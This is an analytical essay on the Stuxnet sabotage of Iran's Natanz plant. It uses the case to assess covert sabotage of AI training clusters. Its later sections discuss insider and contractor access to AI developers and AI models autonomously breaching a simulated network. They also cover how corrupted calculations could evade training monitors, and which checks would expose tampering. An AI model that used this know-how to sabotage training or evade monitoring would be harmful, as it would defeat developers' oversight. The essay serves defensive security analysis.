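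The AIVD may not have known what its agent was carrying. According to DutchNews' *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024), the newspaper found that neither the Dutch cabinet of the time nor the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services had heard about his role. "The Americans used us," one source told the newspaper. The committee questioned ministers about the claims on 18 January 2024 and then saw no reason to ask more, according to its annual report, CIVD's *Verslag van de commissie voor de Inlichtingen- en Veiligheidsdiensten over haar werkzaamheden* (2025). Its members are not allowed to reveal what they heard, so outsiders can't tell whether the answers confirmed or refuted the story.

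Dutch intelligence probably supplied the person who took the first version into the plant. His identity is less certain, and nobody has convincingly explained what he carried it on.

### Five Iranian companies

The later route left much better evidence, because each copy of the malware from 2009 and 2010 contained a list of the computers it had passed through, with the time of each infection. Falliere and colleagues collected 3,280 copies and used these lists to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten initial infections at five organisations with a presence in Iran. The attackers infected four of the five in June and July 2009. They infected two of those again in the spring of 2010, and the fifth that May, when someone plugged the same USB stick into three of its computers.

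The 2009 version infected its first known computer twelve hours after it was completed. That is little time to get a USB stick to Iran, so the attackers may have sent that copy over a network. Falliere and colleagues warn that the times could also be wrong, because a computer's clock might have been set incorrectly.

Symantec did not name the companies, but Kaspersky's November 2014 analysis, *Stuxnet: Zero Victims*, identified them as Foolad Technic, Behpajooh, Neda Industrial Group, Control Gostar Jahed and Kalaye Electric. The first four worked in industrial automation, and Kalaye Electric had helped develop Iran's centrifuges.

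Langner explains that such companies were useful because their staff had permission to enter the plant, while their security was unlikely to be as good as that of Natanz. Sooner or later the staff would bring in a laptop or a USB stick and connect it to the most critical systems, and no guard would object. They didn't need to know that anything was wrong. He thinks security specialists had worried for years about disloyal insiders and overlooked loyal ones who might carry malware in by accident.

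The lists show where the infections began, but not who took the malware into Natanz. That person could have worked for any of the five companies, or for another company infected through them.

### Why the 2009 version had to spread by itself

Langner infers from the new spreading functions that the attackers had lost their direct access. Either they could no longer infect the computers of people who worked at the plant, or the new version attacked motor controls that other contractors had installed, and the attackers had nobody among those contractors.

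The Dutch reports fit the first explanation. If van Sabben died around the start of 2009, the attackers lost him a few months before they released a version that didn't need him. The Dutch reportedly recalled an agent in 2008, which would also fit, whether or not that agent was van Sabben. But Langner was reasoning from the code, years before anyone published van Sabben's name, and no participant has confirmed that losing an agent caused the change.

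The attackers may have had another motive. The malware sent them information about the computers it infected whenever it could reach the internet. Langner points out that they would have learned from this who else the contractors worked for, and might even have found nuclear sites that Iran was hiding.

Spreading without an agent used up valuable tools. The later versions exploited four zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker does not yet know about. They also carried digital certificates stolen from two technology companies, which made Windows treat parts of the malware as legitimate. Falliere and colleagues thought that someone might have entered both companies' premises to steal the certificates, since the two were close together. If so, spreading the malware without an agent in Iran required a burglary elsewhere. The issuer cancelled both certificates within five weeks of the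 first public report of Stuxnet.

The attackers also lost control of who saw the code. The 12,000 infections that Falliere and colleagues traced were spread across 1,800 network domains. The March 2010 version, which the attackers are known to have planted at only one company, accounted for 69 percent of those infections. By the end of September, the malware had sent reports from computers in more than 155 countries, and VirusBlokAda had discovered it.

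The *New York Times* gave a different explanation in 2012. According to its sources, a programming error let the malware spread from the centrifuges' control system to an engineer's computer at Natanz, and from there to the internet. Langner says this is impossible, because an infected controller held only the payload, not the code that spreads the malware. The records support him, since they show that the infections started at companies outside the plant. The exposure was probably a predictable result of sending the malware through contractors, and the attackers seem to have accepted it.

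### The attempt against North Korea

At about the same time, the United States reportedly tried a similar attack on North Korea and failed. Joseph Menn of Reuters reported in May 2015 that Stuxnet's developers had produced a related virus that would activate on computers with Korean-language settings, but that American agents never got it onto the machines that ran the nuclear weapons programme. A former senior intelligence official blamed North Korea's secrecy and the extreme isolation of its communications.

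Menn's sources were anonymous, and one of them had only heard about the failure. If the report is accurate, the two operations come close to a controlled comparison. The NSA led both, within a few years of each other, and already had malware that could attack centrifuges, but in North Korea it apparently lacked a way in. Iran had private engineering firms, foreign suppliers and businessmen who came and went, whereas North Korea allowed very few people to travel or use the internet. The comparison is imperfect because North Korea's secrecy must also have made it hard to learn what equipment the country had. Still, a state with ample money and skill can evidently fail because it lacks access.

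Barnett and Scher count American sabotage of North Korea as a precedent for sabotaging AI, but if Menn's account is right, this attempt is better evidence of how such sabotage can fail.

### Access to an AI company

A GPU cluster is much easier to approach than either country's nuclear sites. Engineers start and monitor training runs from their own desks. Software arrives from outside all the time, and the suppliers of chips, network equipment and cooling systems may each send people to maintain them. The cluster may also belong to another company that rents it out. An intelligence service would therefore have many contractors it could infect and employees it could recruit. Linwei Ding, for example, was a Google employee when he took its files.

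But an attacker who gets into the company still has to reach the systems used for training. The hacker who read OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. A developer can also restrict who may change the code of an important training run, and require a second engineer to approve each change, without disconnecting the cluster from the network.

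Security at the leading companies is probably improving, though they publish little that would prove it. OpenAI says it has tested its safeguards and security controls more heavily because of its Astra models' hacking abilities. This is weak evidence about the security of a training cluster, since the testing is partly meant to stop customers from misusing the models.

An attacker targeting an AI developer would also need lasting access, through either an employee who stayed in the job or a connection that nobody noticed for months. At Natanz, the attackers planted new versions of the malware in three waves between June 2009 and May 2010, even though the plant changed slowly. An AI developer's software changes so often that someone who could get in only once, as van Sabben may have done, would be much less useful.

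### What AI hackers make cheaper

AI models can now do some of this work themselves. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest simulated company network built by the institute, a British government body. Both succeeded in every run they completed, without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The designers had reviewed the network's security and left no deliberate way in, so the models had to find their own. As recently as April, the institute was reporting that a model could take over a small, weakly defended network.

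GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

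The test conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks, though a government might well have a model without any. A mistake in the setup also gave the models more access at the start than the designers had intended. Because no security team was watching the network, the test measured only whether the models could get through. A covert saboteur would also need to know whether they would be caught.

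The middle stage of such an attack, moving from a first foothold in an ordinary company network to the target machines, has become easier. Stuxnet's programmers had to prepare every step of this stage in advance because they could not rely on being able to send the malware instructions once it was inside. An AI model that adapts to what it finds could replace much of this preparation, and it would probably have gotten through the networks of the five Iranian contractors quickly. At an AI company, it might get an attacker from a careless supplier's account to an engineer's workstation in an afternoon.

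The difficulty of the first and last steps has fallen much less. A model running on an attacker's own computers can't cross an air gap, and it would have done little to help the American agents who could not reach North Korea's machines. The test also didn't require the models to work out how to spoil a particular training run unnoticed. If a leading developer used its own models to find and close the easy routes first, an attacker would again need a person with a good reason to be inside, as the planners of the Natanz attack did in 2005.

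## Whether sabotage can pass for ordinary breakdowns

The centrifuges at Natanz often broke anyway, which made Stuxnet's damage easier to mistake for ordinary failures. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, cite officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency who said the failure rate of IR-1 centrifuges could reach 10 percent a year. GPU clusters also break down constantly, so a saboteur might hope that a developer would blame the damage on ordinary faults.

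### What routine breakage hid at Natanz

Natanz had 8,692 centrifuges in place at its peak in November 2009. At a failure rate of 10 percent a year, it would have lost more than two a day. The control-room screens showed working centrifuges as green dots and those the protection system had cut off as grey dots. Langner writes that grey dots were nothing special. Iran often ran the machines about 5 percent below their intended speed so that fewer would break.

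Routine breakage made a single failure unremarkable, but it couldn't hide a surge. If the roughly 1,000 centrifuges Iran replaced all failed within about three months, they failed at four to five times the usual maximum rate. Albright and colleagues considered innocent explanations, such as badly made parts in the worst-hit section of the plant, but noted that these would not explain why the machines had run for so long before failing. Outsiders could see that something was wrong but not what, and the plant's engineers seem to have been in much the same position. The routine breakage therefore probably hid the cause for longer than it hid the damage.

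### How often GPU clusters fail

The best-known failure figures for AI training come from Meta's Llama 3 run in 2024. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of failures on a much smaller cluster, reports that the run used up to 16,384 GPUs and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. That is about one interruption every three hours, or about 17 a year for every 100 GPUs.

A later Meta paper, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), reports 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers in a job on about 32,000 GPUs. If each server held eight GPUs, the usual number, that is about 10 interruptions a year for every 100 GPUs, which happens to match the highest rate for the IR-1.

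The two rates measure different things, because an interrupted training job can often restart on the same chips. *Leto* (2026) cites a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting fixed 73 percent of failures, and data from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, in which it fixed 23 percent. Failure rates also vary widely between clusters. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM has reported hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month.

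Larger clusters fail more often because they have more parts. Salpekar and colleagues put the rate at one failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on a family of models trained on its own chips, also describes hardware interruptions several times an hour.

A saboteur could easily hide a few extra crashes among the many that already occur. Meta's job had about nine interruptions a day, or 276 in a 30-day month. If failures occurred independently, the monthly total would often vary by up to 33 either way by chance, so one extra crash a day might well go unnoticed. But it would achieve very little, because even if each crash wasted half an hour, the developer would lose only 15 hours in the month.

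Engineers can also compare the mix of failure causes with the usual one. Of the 678 interruptions in Meta's list, 155 came from faults in the GPUs' memory and only 2 from the cooling system. Repeated cooling failures would therefore look strange even if the total number of interruptions were normal.

### Wrong answers without an error message

Sometimes a faulty chip returns a wrong number and the job keeps running. Engineers call this silent data corruption. Each training step builds on the one before, so a single wrong number can affect everything that follows. Covert sabotage of a training run would look more like this than like a crash, so the natural rate of silent corruption is a better guide than the crash rate to how easily sabotage could pass for an ordinary fault.

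The rate of data corruption is much lower. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checked calculations during ByteDance's training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours and found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days, which is close to what Google expected in *Gemini* (2023), its report on an earlier model. But only about 3 GPUs in 1,000 were found to be corrupting data in a year, roughly a thirtieth of the rate at which Meta's job was interrupted.

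Older counts probably missed many cases, because most of the 18 incidents set off no alarm in the training software. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) also warns that reported incidents understate the damage, because a permanently faulty GPU can distort a model without any visible anomaly. The true rate may therefore be higher than reported, which would give a saboteur somewhat more cover.

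*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence of what such faults do to a model. A cloud provider gave the researchers access to 15 servers that had failed its tests by producing wrong answers. They paired each one with a healthy server and ran the same training job on both. Their software made every calculation exactly repeatable, so any difference in results had to come from the faulty hardware.

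They first looked at individual calculations inside the model. Some servers made errors often and others made none in this test, and on the worst servers the wrong numbers could be off by a factor of more than 100. They then measured the effect on the gradient, the set of adjustments that training calculates for the weights at each step. The errors there were small, at most 5.1 percent of the gradient's size.

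When researchers trained models from scratch and let the errors build up, the loss (the standard measure of a model's error) was nearly identical on the faulty and healthy servers. But the weights drifted apart, so the faulty servers were producing different models that seemed about equally good. One faulty server made no errors for 450 steps before its weights began to drift too.

Finally, the researchers trained an existing model further on six sets of questions. Most of the faulty servers produced models about as accurate as those from healthy servers, and the models' answers differed no more than they would have after shuffling the training data. But on one server, the loss spiked near the end of training on one task, and the finished model got every question wrong. Two other servers had similar spikes earlier in training, and their models recovered.

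Training seems to tolerate most small, random errors. However, Ma and colleagues used single servers and fairly short runs, and they saw no loss spikes when training from scratch, although these do occur in practice. Each of their models also ran entirely on faulty hardware, whereas one bad chip in a large cluster would be among thousands of good ones. The faults were also accidental, and errors chosen for their effect could do more harm than random ones of the same size.

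### Why engineers might blame something else

Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, counted about 55,000 incidents in three months across 778,135 training jobs. About 11 percent were hangs, slowdowns or meaningless results that gave no clear sign of their source. In another 17 percent, engineers had stopped the job to change its code or data. The same symptom could have different causes. Of 62 memory-access errors in large jobs over one month, 41 came from the engineers' code and 21 from the equipment.

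*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 GPUs at ByteDance that silently corrupted data, and found that engineers often spent days or weeks looking for software bugs before they considered the hardware. In one case, they started ten runs from the same checkpoint. The loss jumped in the first two runs, stayed normal in the next two and jumped again in several later ones, at different steps. A software bug would normally appear at the same step each time, so the engineers eventually suspected a chip. This is the best evidence that a saboteur could waste a developer's time, since even accidental faults in one chip have done so.

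Operators may also choose not to investigate. Because an idle cluster is expensive, ByteDance's system removes suspect machines quickly instead of finding out exactly what went wrong, and it will remove a group of eight when only one or two are probably faulty. If its tests find nothing, it treats the problem as temporary and restarts the job. Poolside trained a model on 6,144 GPUs, and its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar policy of alerting an engineer only when automatic recovery fails. These are sensible ways to deal with accidents, but they mean that engineers may never look closely at an isolated failure.

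New equipment makes it harder to know what failure rate is normal. Meta recently added AMD chips to a fleet that had been all Nvidia. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that the AMD chips' rate of training failures has more than halved from its peak as engineers fixed unfamiliar problems. A developer that moves to a new chip every year or two will often be in this early period, when engineers are still finding and fixing such problems.

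### What each defence would reveal

The simplest defences monitor the equipment. ByteDance's system checks its servers every few seconds and can detect an overheating GPU within 10 seconds. Such checks would detect the effects of an attack on the cooling or the network almost immediately, but engineers might still mistake the attack for a fault.

A slow cluster is harder to diagnose because all its chips slow down together. Slowdowns are also common. *MCCL* (2026) cites research in which those caused by network congestion lasted 72 minutes on average. Meta has built a tool that identifies which GPU the others are waiting for. To test it, Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 hangs in jobs that used hundreds of GPUs, and the tool identified the right server 97.8 percent of the time. A tool like this would locate harm that stops or slows a run, but would not detect wrong answers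 that arrived on time.

To catch wrong answers, developers watch the loss and the gradient at every step. A sudden jump in either can stop the job or trigger tests. This reveals abrupt damage, but Ma and colleagues showed that the loss can look normal while the weights drift.

Repeating a calculation is a stronger check. When a step looks suspicious, Google's system runs it again and compares checksums, which are short codes computed from each chip's results. Google repeated about 0.25 percent of the steps in training Gemini 2.5, and 6 percent of those repeats, or about one step in 6,700 overall, exposed real hardware corruption. Google can now find faulty chips in a few minutes instead of many hours.

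ByteDance has made similar progress. Zheng and colleagues describe a system that gives the same data to two groups of machines and compares the results. It has handled 40 incidents and cut diagnosis time from days to under an hour. Lei and colleagues' system is more useful against a careful saboteur, because it checks calculations even when the loss looks normal. It slowed training by 0.86 percent, and after ByteDance introduced it, other methods found one more case of corruption.

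Ordinary hardware tests are much less reliable. Wan and colleagues found that Nvidia's own diagnostic tool missed about 30 percent of GPUs with silent corruption, while Zheng and colleagues say that general stress tests missed more than 60 percent. Many faults appear only with particular data, and some appear only rarely. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on one faulty GPU and got a different result once.

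Comparing results across machines reveals a bad chip, but if every machine ran the same altered program, their results might agree, as they did on the networks that fast16 infected.

Natural faults also follow a pattern that sabotage might not. Every incident that Lei and colleagues confirmed came from a permanent defect that recurred on the same GPU. If the errors continued after engineers replaced the hardware, a bad chip would be an unlikely cause. The engineers would probably suspect a bug next, and ByteDance's system would roll back to an earlier version of the code. If that fixed the problem, they could compare the two versions and might find the saboteur's change.

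Good records make such a comparison easier. Poolside keeps the code and settings for every run in one place. It can trace each checkpoint to the run that produced it, and training data to the original documents. These records would help reveal tampering with the settings or the data, unless the attacker could also change the records.

Tests of the model itself can reveal harm that every earlier check has missed. Meta has found silent corruption this way during training. In one case, engineers found that 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion had suddenly become enormous, and traced them to a faulty server. Damage spread thinly through the whole model would be much harder to trace. But the more accurately a developer can forecast a model's performance, the smaller the shortfall it will find suspicious. Google said in 2025 that it had improved its forecasts of coding performance.

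A saboteur would therefore have to cause more error than training tolerates, but not enough to set off an alarm. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, studied intermittent faults in small models of up to 1.3 billion weights. Some faults behaved like harmless noise, while others made the loss jump or left lasting changes in the weights. Repeating the latest step whenever an update looked harmful limited the damage. The chances of covert sabotage depend heavily on the size of the gap between harmless and conspicuous errors, which is unknown for frontier models.

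On present evidence, occasional crashes caused by sabotage in a GPU cluster could easily pass for ordinary breakdowns, but they would do little harm. Faulty calculations that could ruin a model would be much harder to disguise. Sabotage of the IR-1 centrifuges was easier to mistake for ordinary breakdowns because those were frequent and each one destroyed a machine.

### The data that would settle it

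Developers could start by publishing how many failures they never explain. Meta listed only 7 of its 678 interruptions as unknown, but sabotage could also be hidden among the 61 listed as "NCCL Watchdog Timeouts", which means that the software connecting the GPUs waited too long for a reply. Such a timeout is a symptom that could have almost any cause. A more useful figure would be the share of failures that engineers traced to a particular defect and then reproduced.

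A blind exercise would be even more informative. Meta's 1,500 deliberate hangs tested a diagnostic tool, not whether engineers would recognise sabotage. A developer's security team could sabotage some experimental runs so that they damaged the model, without telling the engineers which. It would record how many of the sabotaged runs the engineers noticed, how long they took, what they blamed, and how often they raised the alarm over an untouched run. If they caught nearly every run that produced a noticeably worse model, hidden sabotage would be unlikely to work. If they usually blamed the data or their own methods, the comparison with Natanz would look much stronger.

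The security team would also need to know how much two unsabotaged runs of the same model differ, since a shortfall within that range would not look suspicious. Developers can measure this cheaply on small models, but few could afford to repeat a frontier run just to find out.

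## How long Stuxnet delayed Iranian enrichment

Any estimate of the delay depends on a guess about what Iran would have done without Stuxnet. Published estimates range from no delay to five years or more, even though outsiders all had the same public records.

### What the inspectors counted

Those records come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visited Natanz regularly and reported to its board about every three months. They counted how many centrifuges Iran had installed and how many were enriching, meaning Iran was feeding them gas. Iran estimated how much enriched uranium it had made, and the inspectors checked the total each year with a physical inventory. The weights below are for uranium hexafluoride gas, which is about two-thirds uranium. Iran was enriching it to about 3.5 percent uranium-235.

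Production began in February 2007. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), Iran had made 839 kilograms by 17 November 2008, or about 40 a month. The table covers the next two years. The first three output figures come from Jones's *Iran's Rapid Enrichment Progress* (2012) and were converted from kilograms of uranium. The rest come from David Albright and his colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security. The installed totals for February 2009, August 2009 and May 2010 are estimates based on the number of cascades.

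| Date | Installed | Enriching | Output in the preceding period (kg a month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2009 | at least 5,412 | 3,936 | 77 |
| 31 May 2009 | 7,221 | 4,920 | 78 |
| 12 August 2009 | about 8,300 | 4,592 | 84 |
| 2 November 2009 | 8,692 | 3,936 | 86 |
| 29 January 2010 | 8,610 | 3,772 | 117 |
| 24 May 2010 | about 8,500 | 3,936 | 120 |
| 28 August 2010 | 8,856 | 3,772 | 116 |
| 5 November 2010 | 8,426 | 4,816 | 133 |

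Iran kept installing centrifuges until November 2009, but by then the number enriching uranium had fallen by a fifth since the end of May. That number took until November 2010 to recover almost to its May level. Monthly output rose by about 70 percent over the same two years.

### The machines Iran removed

Nearly all the trouble was in A26, the second of the three modules that held centrifuges. At the end of May 2009, 12 of its 18 cascades were enriching. Albright and colleagues show the number falling to ten by 12 August and six by 2 November. At first Iran stopped feeding these cascades and left them under vacuum, usually with the rotors still spinning. By the end of January 2010 it had disconnected centrifuges in 11 cascades. It had also removed all the centrifuges from one cascade in the newest module, A28, and was removing them from another, though neither cascade had ever held gas.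 The oldest module, A24, had 17 or 18 cascades enriching throughout.

The 11 cascades held 1,804 centrifuges. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2010) doesn't say how many of them Iran disconnected or why, so the usual figure of about 1,000 broken machines is an estimate. It may be too high, since *Supplement to Iran's Gas Centrifuge Program* (Albright and Walrond, 2010) raises the possibility that Iran was moving some of the centrifuges to another site. It may also be too low, because Iran could have quickly replaced machines that broke in the cascades still enriching, and a quarterly count would have missed those failures.

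The number of installed centrifuges fell by only 82 between November and January because the inspectors kept counting the disconnected machines. Albright and Walrond excluded those machines and counted 6,724.

Some damage seems to have lasted through the following year. In August 2010, six cascades in A26 were neither enriching nor under vacuum. That November the IAEA (2010) counted 54 cascades, six of which Iran had enlarged from 164 centrifuges to 174. The plant would have held 8,916 centrifuges if every cascade had been full, but the inspectors counted 8,426, so about 490 places were probably empty.

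The timing roughly fits Stuxnet. The 2009 version infected its first known computer in late June. If it caused the first two cascades to stop enriching, it must have reached the plant and attacked within about seven weeks, but Albright and colleagues thought it could have taken months to reach the control systems. The older version might still have been active, or A26 might have had some other problem. Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's nuclear agency, said in November 2010 that malware had arrived "one year and several months ago". He also said that Iran had caught it before it harmed any equipment. That is hard to believe if the malware caused the loss of so many centrifuges.

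### The rise in output

Average output rose 36 percent, from 86 kilograms a month in the previous reporting period to 117 between late November 2009 and late January 2010, while the 11 cascades were out of use for at least part of the time.

Part of the explanation is that Iran put more gas through the cascades that were running. By the inspectors' figures, it fed in about 910 kilograms a month in the year to October 2009 and about 1,120 a month that winter. It also needed less gas for each kilogram of product, 9.8 kilograms instead of about 11.2. Perhaps the engineers had become better at running the machines, or had concentrated their effort on the ones that worked. Albright and colleagues found that this figure rose again between February and August 2010, though output held steady.

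The winter figure is open to doubt because it is Iran's own estimate. Iran said it had made 257 kilograms, but the inspectors found only 159 in the product cylinders. If the cylinders had held everything Iran made, output would have fallen to about 70 kilograms a month. Most of the missing 98 kilograms was probably in cold traps, which freeze the gas on its way to the cylinders. Iran had emptied the traps for the inventory in November, and they would have been filling up again. Albright and Walrond found the gap somewhat larger than they expected.

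The rise is still credible for two reasons. First, Iran's estimate for the previous year was 924 kilograms, slightly less than the 969 that Albright and Walrond derived from the inspectors' inventory for roughly the same period. Second, output stayed close to 120 kilograms a month into the summer of 2010, long after the traps should have filled. In September 2010 the IAEA still could not confirm the balance for the year to November 2009, because Iran had underestimated how much uranium was held up in the plant's equipment. But such an error would have to be very large to turn the rise into a fall.

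### The estimates and their methods

Albright and colleagues based their judgement on the number of cascades and machines out of use, and did not estimate the delay in months. They noted that the gain in output could have hidden the damage, since the centrifuges were still producing far less than they were designed to. In a February 2011 update, they called the attack's effect significant but acknowledged that Iran had kept adding to its stockpile, according to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011).

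The update also gave a reason to think the loss would matter later, but that reason proved wrong, or at least premature. As quoted in the Iran Times, the institute put Iran's total at 11,000 centrifuges, including those Stuxnet destroyed, and suspected that Iran might be close to the most it could build. If so, a thousand broken machines would have been 9 percent of all the IR-1s Iran could ever have. But Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges by the time of the 2015 nuclear deal.

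Langner estimated that Stuxnet delayed Iranian enrichment by two years, the most frequently quoted figure, but he did not show how he reached it. His expertise is in industrial control systems, and his study covers what the code did in much more detail than how much uranium Iran failed to enrich. He also acknowledged that the outcome at the plant was unclear.

Officials gave longer estimates with even less explanation. In January 2011, Broad and colleagues reported in the *New York Times* that Secretary of State Hillary Clinton and Meir Dagan, the retiring head of Mossad, both believed Iran's nuclear efforts had been set back by several years. Both were describing the whole programme, not just the effect of malware. Eurasia Review's *Report Shows Iran Improved Uranium Enrichment In 2010* notes that Clinton credited international sanctions with slowing enrichment. The *Times* article that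 revealed the operation in June 2012 cited internal Obama administration estimates of eighteen months to two years, and added that some experts inside and outside the government doubted them. By 2016, the *Times* put Stuxnet's own contribution at about a year.

The officials may have learned things from intercepted Iranian communications that outsiders did not know, but they also had a reason to make the delay sound long, because they wanted Israel to hold off on an air strike.

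The largest estimate comes from the security company Kaspersky. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?* quotes the company as saying that Stuxnet may have set back Iran's progress towards a nuclear weapon by "five years or more". This is the least plausible of the estimates, at least for enrichment, because according to Jones, Iran had roughly tripled its 2009 output by May 2012.

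Ivanka Barzashka, then a researcher at King's College London, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. She relied on the inspectors' annual inventories, which she considered the most credible information available, and found that the plant's performance had improved from year to year, including during the period of the attack. Infosecurity Magazine quotes her conclusion that "it is evident that there was no setback during that period". She thought the benefits to Iran included better security and a widespread belief abroad that the programme was in trouble, which left Iran free to "progress quietly".

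Barzashka's finding is solid if a setback means a fall in output, but less so if it means falling behind where Iran would have been without Stuxnet, since she allowed that growth might otherwise have been faster. In her article's abstract, she more cautiously calls the evidence of impact "circumstantial and inconclusive". The argument that Iran benefited is weaker. The belief that Iran was in trouble may have reduced the pressure on it, but the United States and Europe tightened their sanctions in the same years.

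Jones reached a similar conclusion to Barzashka's, calling it a "continuing myth" that cyberattacks had significantly reduced Iran's production. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, the research group that published his work, had already found in a 2010 analysis that technical trouble was hard to reconcile with rising output, though it wrote that analysis before anyone had connected Stuxnet with Natanz.

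### The same data, several delays

Output per centrifuge shows how people could disagree this much without anyone misreading the records. In the period ending in November 2009, the plant made 86 kilograms a month, with 3,936 centrifuges enriching at the end, or about 22 grams per centrifuge. In the next period, it made 117 kilograms a month with 3,772 centrifuges, or about 31 grams each.

Iran took a little over 11 months, from 23 November 2009 to 31 October 2010, to make 1,375 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride. The delay is that time minus the time Iran would have needed without Stuxnet.

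- Suppose Iran had kept 4,920 centrifuges enriching, as at the end of May 2009, and each had gone on making 22 grams a month. The plant would have produced about 108 kilograms a month and needed almost 13 months. Iran did better than that, so there was no delay.
- Suppose the same 4,920 centrifuges had each made 31 grams. They would have produced about 153 kilograms a month and needed nine months, so the delay was a little over two months.
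- Suppose all 8,692 centrifuges installed in November 2009 had started enriching at once, at 31 grams each. They would have produced about 270 kilograms a month and needed about five months, so the delay was about six months.

The third assumption gives a longer delay when extended to May 2012. Iran had made 6,197 kilograms by 11 May 2012. A plant producing 270 kilograms a month from late November 2009 would have reached that total about 13 months earlier. This calculation strongly favors a long delay, because it attributes every machine Iran left idle to the malware and allows no time to bring new cascades into use. Langner's proposed two-year delay would also require assuming that Iran would have enriched with many more machines than it had in 2009, or run them much better than it did.

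Counting centrifuges rather than their output also suggests a long delay. Iran had 4,920 centrifuges enriching at the end of May 2009 and still had slightly fewer 17 months later. Those 17 months are close to the lower official estimate of 18 months, but nobody has published the officials' method, so the match may be a coincidence.

Even the output per centrifuge is uncertain. Inspectors counted the machines on particular days, and nobody outside the plant knows the average number running between visits. *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* (Albright, Stricker and Walrond, 2010) found that output per centrifuge had dropped by about 10 percent by November 2010. But Iran had started another 1,044 centrifuges at some point since the last count. If most of them started late, they would have added a lot to the count but very little to the output, so output per centrifuge would have appeared to drop even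 if the machines were working as well as before.

Analysts also disagree when they measure performance in separative work units (SWU), which express how much isotope separation a centrifuge does. Albright and Walrond calculated that each IR-1 did about 0.6 SWU a year in late 2009 and 0.9 that winter. The Federation of American Scientists' *Calculating the Capacity of Fordow* also used the inspectors' data but arrived at 0.44. There is more agreement that performance improved. A later study by the federation, summarised by Eurasia Review, found that the centrifuges performed 60 percent better in 2010 than in the year before. Dividing output by the average number of machines in the table gives nearly the same increase.

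### Why so many centrifuges stood idle

Most of the disagreement is about the machines that Iran had installed but was not using. In August 2010, inspectors counted 8,856 installed centrifuges, of which 3,772 were enriching. The other 5,084 seem to be the 5,000 spare centrifuges in Langner's account, and most of them were already standing in the cascade hall.

If Iran had left the idle centrifuges off by choice, losing 1,000 machines wasted some metal and labour but hardly reduced its output of enriched uranium. But if engineers were afraid to start them because machines kept breaking for no visible reason, the malware was keeping more than half the plant out of use. The delay could then be several times what the broken machines alone would suggest.

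The public figures are consistent with either explanation or a mixture of both. Albright and Walrond noted in March 2010 that Iran did not seem focused on adding centrifuges at Natanz, and thought it might be dealing with unexpected problems or giving priority to Fordow, its second enrichment plant. By May 2012, Iran had 8,818 centrifuges at Natanz in cascades that were enriching, slightly more than it had installed there in November 2009. Taking two and a half years to put that many machines to work was slow even for Iran. Engineers had begun installing A26 by early 2008, and 12 of its 18 cascades were enriching by June 2009. Stuxnet is a plausible cause of the slowdown after that, but so are several other factors.

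The IR-1 centrifuge's poor design also slowed enrichment. Langner estimates that it performed at best half as well as it could have, probably because Iran lowered the gas pressure to protect the rotors. Sanctions contributed too. Siemens stopped selling Iran its controllers after the inspectors found that Iran had probably diverted some to the nuclear programme, and Iran had to change its suppliers of frequency converters several times. Albright and colleagues thought that efforts to disrupt this trade had slowed the programme significantly. Because Iran was also short of parts and working with a bad design, attributing the whole slowdown to Stuxnet overstates its effect.

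A24 ran fairly well while A26 broke down. The difference between the two would be a rough measure of Stuxnet's effect, but only if the malware infected A26 and not A24. Albright and colleagues suggest that A24 may have used makes of frequency converter that the 2009 version did not attack, but Iran never told the inspectors which converters it had installed. Langner also points out that nobody knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected.

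The length of the delay also depends on what Stuxnet was supposed to delay. Lost output is the right measure for a large stockpile, but it may hardly matter for a first bomb. Iran had 2,065 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride by the end of January 2010, which Albright and Walrond thought was enough, with further enrichment, for one or two weapons. They estimated that Natanz could produce the weapon-grade uranium for one bomb in six months or less. Most of that material existed before Iran disconnected the machines in A26. Iran did not try to make a bomb from it, so any delay to a first weapon was hypothetical.

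The only stoppage with clear dates came later, in November 2010. No cascade at Natanz was enriching on 16 November, and 28 cascades were running again by 22 November. At the recent rate, a week's stoppage would have reduced output by about 30 kilograms. Iran gave no reason for it. It may have been repairing damage or clearing its computers of the malware, which it had known about for months.

The records suggest that Stuxnet did little to slow the growth of Iran's stockpile in 2010 and may have delayed the plant's expansion by some months. They support a delay of about a year at most, and only if the malware was the main reason the machines were idle.

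### Compared with bombing

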